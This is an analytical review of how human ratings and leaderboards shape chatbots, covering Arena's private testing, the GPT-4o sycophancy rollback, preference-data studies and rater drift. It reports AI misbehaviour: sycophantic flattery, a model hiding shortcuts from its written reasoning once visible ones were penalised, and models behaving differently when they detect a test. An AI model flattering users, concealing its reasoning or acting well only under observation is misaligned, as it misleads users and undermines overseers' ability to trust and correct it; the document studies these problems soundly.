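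Constitutions fit the same scheme. A company that writes the principles extends its own judgement. Having the public write them gives the public some authority, but a language model still interprets the principles in each case.

### Whether language models can keep the context

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, are optimistic about letting models do this kind of reading. They start from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description", an account of what an action means to the people involved. A thin description of a thumbs-up records only the gesture, while a thick one explains whether it meant approval or, as in parts of the Middle East, contempt. Large institutions have relied on thin descriptions because only people could write or interpret thick ones, and no institution could afford to hire enough people to do it. Kommers and colleagues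 argue that language models now remove much of this constraint, so a hospital or platform could use thick descriptions alongside standard measures.

Their most concrete proposal builds on qualitative coding, in which a researcher writes a guide to what counts as, for example, a sign of distress, then uses it to score each text from 0 to 3. A model would write and apply a new guide for each situation, and trained people would check a sample. The output could still be a number, but the categories would fit the situation instead of coming from a single form used for everyone.

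Models have sometimes agreed with human coders more than the humans agreed with one another. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a model code PRISM statements using their guide. Its agreement with the main human coder was 0.55, slightly higher than a second person's 0.49. In the study of posts on X, GPT-4o's agreement with people was at first 0.165, lower than the 0.201 among people themselves. It rose to 0.294 after training on posts with high agreement, and to 0.334 in a version that also used each person's answers to 25 test questions.

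The main objection is that the model's reading becomes the new standard category. Kommers and colleagues warn that their own approach might only make standardisation "harder to discern". Anyone can see that a census form has no box for Khmer, but people may not notice which distinctions a model ignores when it sorts free text. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, Johnson (2026) similarly argues that the wording of a prompt helps determine what a researcher can measure.

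Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale have already tried this on a small scale. Before writing their own guide, they asked a model to develop one while it read the PRISM statements. Its categories were useful at first, but became too broad or redundant as it read more, and it rarely corrected them. A newer model might do better, but it might also share the leanings that Zhang and colleagues found in 21 models. Their study covered only what models write, and a model that never writes a religious statement could in principle still read one accurately.

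The results from X are more consistent with the objection than they first appear. Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the 600 posts that people agreed about most, so it learned the typical reading. A typical reading tends to match a person's own reading better than another individual's does, because averaging partly cancels out personal quirks. The average of the other raters' answers, which scored 0.260, also beat a single rater. The model's score therefore doesn't show that it could recognise an unusual reading. The personalised version comes closer to showing this, but it has only 25 answers from each person.

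Language models greatly reduce the work of reading responses, but someone still has to decide which statements count as the same. A developer could at least show people the model's summary of what they wrote and ask whether it is right. Participants in the moral graph trial overwhelmingly endorsed the cards from their interviews. Checking summaries this way would catch a misreading of one person, but not the detail lost later, when the developer sorts thousands of approved summaries into a few groups.

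## Leaderboards and user ratings: how scores change chatbots, their makers and their users

Datasets such as PRISM record how people rated some chatbots' answers at one time. When companies compete over scores based on such ratings, the companies, their models and the raters can all change.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or click "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the site in *Chatbot Arena*, when it had collected 240,000 votes, and reported that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

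Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. The formula gives more credit for beating a strong model than a weak one, whereas ranking by share of wins would favor models that mostly faced weak opponents. On the resulting scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, counting a tie as half a win. A 10-point lead corresponds to about 51%, so a model can rank several places above another while being only slightly more popular.

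A rank also doesn't show whether people were satisfied. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) calculates its own ratings from Arena's votes and counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the same as a tie. Two models that voters reject therefore get the same result as two that voters like equally.

### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million contests and found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, then publish only one score. They counted 27 such versions tested by Meta between January and March 2025, when it was about to release its Llama 4 models. In the same period they counted 10 from Google and none from academic labs. The researchers acknowledge that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete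 on Arena.

Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model exaggerates its quality even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on who happened to vote. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models, and chance typically moves each score about 5 points up or down. The highest score will on average be about 10 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

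Arena replied that the margins of error of the two scores overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise, though the two sides disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that they had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) independently estimates a similar gain of about 10 points from picking the best of 27 versions when each model has roughly 3,500 votes, though the gain was 56 points in a much smaller sample.

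Ten points can move a model up a few places among close rivals but can't take a weak model to the top. A company gains more if its versions really differ, since it can then release the one that voters like best. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, though their margins of error still overlap slightly. Arena's operators defended such selection in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

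The effect of leaderboards is less positive if the model that wins votes isn't the one people get. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in Arena that differed from the one it released. Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

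Companies can also train on the prompts they receive through Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On 500 test prompts taken from Arena, the copies' win rates against a Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On a general knowledge exam, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the third. Arena objected that a language model had graded the answers to the 500 prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure what a company would gain with human voters. The experiment still suggests a model can get better at answering Arena-style prompts without becoming better in general.

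Access to these prompts is uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. A high rank therefore brings a company more data, which it can use to keep that rank. Ranks could become partly self-fulfilling, as with law schools, though Singh and colleagues didn't measure how much any company had gained.

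### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company can test privately, suggesting three at a time. Arena did neither, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing.

In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, added a "preliminary" tag to warn readers about the scores of models that had gone through anonymous testing (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). The tag stays until enough people have voted on the public version. These new votes reduce the effect of luck, but the model's developer keeps the advantage of having picked the version that voters like best. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. A company that wants a score shortly before a public release must now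 confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

Arena has become a large business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena sells this service to AI developers, among others, so it has a financial reason to please the companies it ranks. It also has a reason to protect its reputation, since few people would pay for evaluations they considered rigged.

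Arena has also begun to rank models on alignment, for example on whether they take actions the user didn't ask for or falsely report finishing a task. Companies now have a reason to raise that score too.

### Using a ranking without trusting it

Researchers can distrust leaderboards and still use them, like the law school deans who condemned the U.S. News ranking. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists for *The Trust Paradox* and concluded that all eight both distrusted leaderboards and used them. One interviewee compared a ranking to "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a rough first guess about which models to try.

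The pattern looks less universal in the paper's own counts. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one to narrow their options. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues.

The clearest pressure came from other researchers. All three interviewees in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top models. The interviewees in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy did not report this expectation. In much of machine learning, researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) calls this norm the field's "iron rule". Researchers who doubt the scores still have to satisfy reviewers. Sadeghi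 and colleagues recruited through one university department and its contacts, so their interviews can't show how common this pressure is.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. On 28 April, the company began restoring an earlier version.

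OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

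| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 8 | 6 |
| Reward from users' clicks | 4 | 9 |
| **Total if clicks get 10% of the weight** | **7.6** | **6.3** |
| **Total if clicks get 40% of the weight** | **6.4** | **7.2** |

Neither answer changes, and no rater changes their mind, but with the larger weight training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company didn't report results from removing only the reward based on users' clicks, so its account is plausible but doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that reward.

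Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI measured its success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that please them without helping them, neither the reward nor the trial will reveal the problem. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and regret the advice a year later, when they can no longer rate it. OpenAI has since promised to let testers' concerns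 block a release even when the metrics are good.

### Whether preference labels teach flattery

Many people think chatbots are sycophantic because raters like to be agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They counted agreement as sycophancy only when the user needed correction or resistance, because agreeing with a true statement isn't flattery.

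The team sampled three datasets of human choices and had a language model score 41,783 examples. It judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for an explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 other examples, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of a majority of three human judges 92% of the time. The researchers then compared the answers that raters preferred with the alternatives:

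| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 data from crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Often they had good reason to, because the user was right. But Arena voters also favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, by 23.4 points. On such claims, the raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way, by 2.3 points. (Smitha Milli, one of the researchers, had also helped to build Community Alignment.)

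Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data are a weak source of sycophancy, limited to particular kinds of claims and datasets. This fairly summarizes the averages, but the effect isn't weak where the gap reaches 23 points. A small bias toward sycophancy in the labels can also grow when a developer trains a model heavily on the resulting rewards. The researchers didn't train a model on the three datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce.

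They did run a training experiment with AI judges. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write two grading rubrics for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. Some rubrics openly rewarded agreement. The rubric rewarding social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

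After 10 training steps, small models trained on rubrics that rewarded the values agreed inappropriately only 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.9% versus 36.9%). A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so rewarding the values added only about 2 points. The experiment shows that training can amplify a bias in a rubric, but the researchers chose values that would make this easy to see. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions.

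The largest effect they measured came without any training, from placing a short profile of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The result fits OpenAI's report that memory sometimes made flattery worse. It also means that a developer could correct every preference label and still have a flattering chatbot.

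### Voters who became harder to please

People who complain that a chatbot has got worse may be right, since companies update models without changing their names, but users' standards may also have risen. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that hadn't changed.

Voters increasingly thought that neither answer was good enough, but they continued to agree on which was better. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Throughout 2024, however, the stronger model in a pair won about the same share of decisive votes.

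A change in who votes can't explain all of this, because the same voters became harsher over time. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. Across the whole site, however, the share of rejections hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. In that time the models improved so much that a typical one from the final month would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the first. People's standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

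Chen and colleagues infer that better AI raised those standards, but their data can't confirm it. They had no record of which other chatbots people had used. Voters weren't harsher in the vote right after they saw a strong model on Arena, so any such effect must build up slowly. The researchers had labels for features of the prompts, such as difficulty, but not the text, and people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed. They also tracked voters by network address, which several people can share.

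Whatever the cause, a thumbs-down from 2024 may not mean the same thing as one from 2023. A company that pools such clicks over several years mixes different standards, and one that tracks them may think a stable product is getting worse. Comparisons between two answers seem less affected by such changes. For ratings of single answers, Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the tests and subtracting the drift in their ratings. When they tried this on 18 models, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. The NOAA panel's proposal to compare each new oil spill with a few reference spills used the same idea. But if people now need more from a chatbot, a developer that corrects for the change will be aiming at an old standard.

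### Guidelines and pay

Rating instructions probably affect labels too, but the evidence is less direct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that their three datasets differ partly because raters had different roles. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests, Arena's voters chose for themselves, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values. But the people, prompts and answers also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

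A better test keeps the material the same and varies the task at random. In 2023, Christoph Kern and colleagues did this by having people label posts for hate speech and offensive language using five versions of a form. The versions produced noticeably different shares of hateful and offensive labels, and models trained on those labels made different predictions. The form of a task can therefore change the data, and the guidelines for rating chatbots probably affect the ratings too.

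The effect of pay is harder to assess. Branford and Kraft describe low and unstable pay among people who label data for AI. That is a reason for concern about the workers, but it doesn't show that higher pay would change their labels. In a 2009 study of online crowdwork, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. The tasks in that study, such as sorting images, had right answers, and a rater who has to weigh honesty against kindness may respond differently to being rushed or badly paid.

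### Whether chatbots change people's values

If chatbots change what people believe or how they write, developers could later collect those changes as human judgements. Experiments have found short-term effects of this kind. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their writing leaned towards that side, as did their opinions in a survey afterwards. In a smaller 2025 study, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans.

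Flattery can also affect judgement. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A developer that trained a chatbot on such ratings would make it more flattering, which could then affect more people.

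However, the full cycle is still a conjecture. Opinions would have to stay changed long enough to affect later ratings, and developers would have to collect enough of those ratings to change a model. The experiments cover only the early steps. Chen and colleagues' voters come closer to showing a lasting effect, but they changed their standards for chatbots, which are very different from views on abortion or honesty.

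Chatbots' opinions can also enter the data in a simpler way, without changing anyone's values. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it. If raters do the same when explaining their choices, a developer may collect a chatbot's opinions and record them as human ones.

### Training is not the same as reacting to a measure

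A flattering chatbot and a law school that games its ranking both raise a score without the improvement it was supposed to represent, but the process is different. Deans know about the ranking, guess how rivals will respond and decide what to do. A language model's training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely even if the model has no information about the scoring, so the model becomes more flattering if flattery scores well.

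This difference affects which remedies work. U.S. News could make gaming harder by keeping part of its formula secret, because deans would have to guess what to change. Hiding a reward model's formula from a language model wouldn't help, because the algorithm finds what scores well by trial and error. Penalising visible signs of a problem can fail for the same reason. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

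Companies and users can question what a score means. OpenAI withdrew a model that users had rated well after deciding that the ratings had misled the company. Law schools boycotted the U.S. News rankings, and researchers who distrust a leaderboard can ask a colleague instead. A model in training cannot reject its reward in this way, so someone at the company has to notice when the reward favors the wrong behavior.

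The contrast isn't absolute, because some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. When Arena announced its new funding, it gave this as a reason for testing models in ordinary use, according to IT之家. Such a model does respond to being measured, much as an employee works harder when the manager is watching. A developer then has to check both whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour and whether the model behaves well only when it detects a test.
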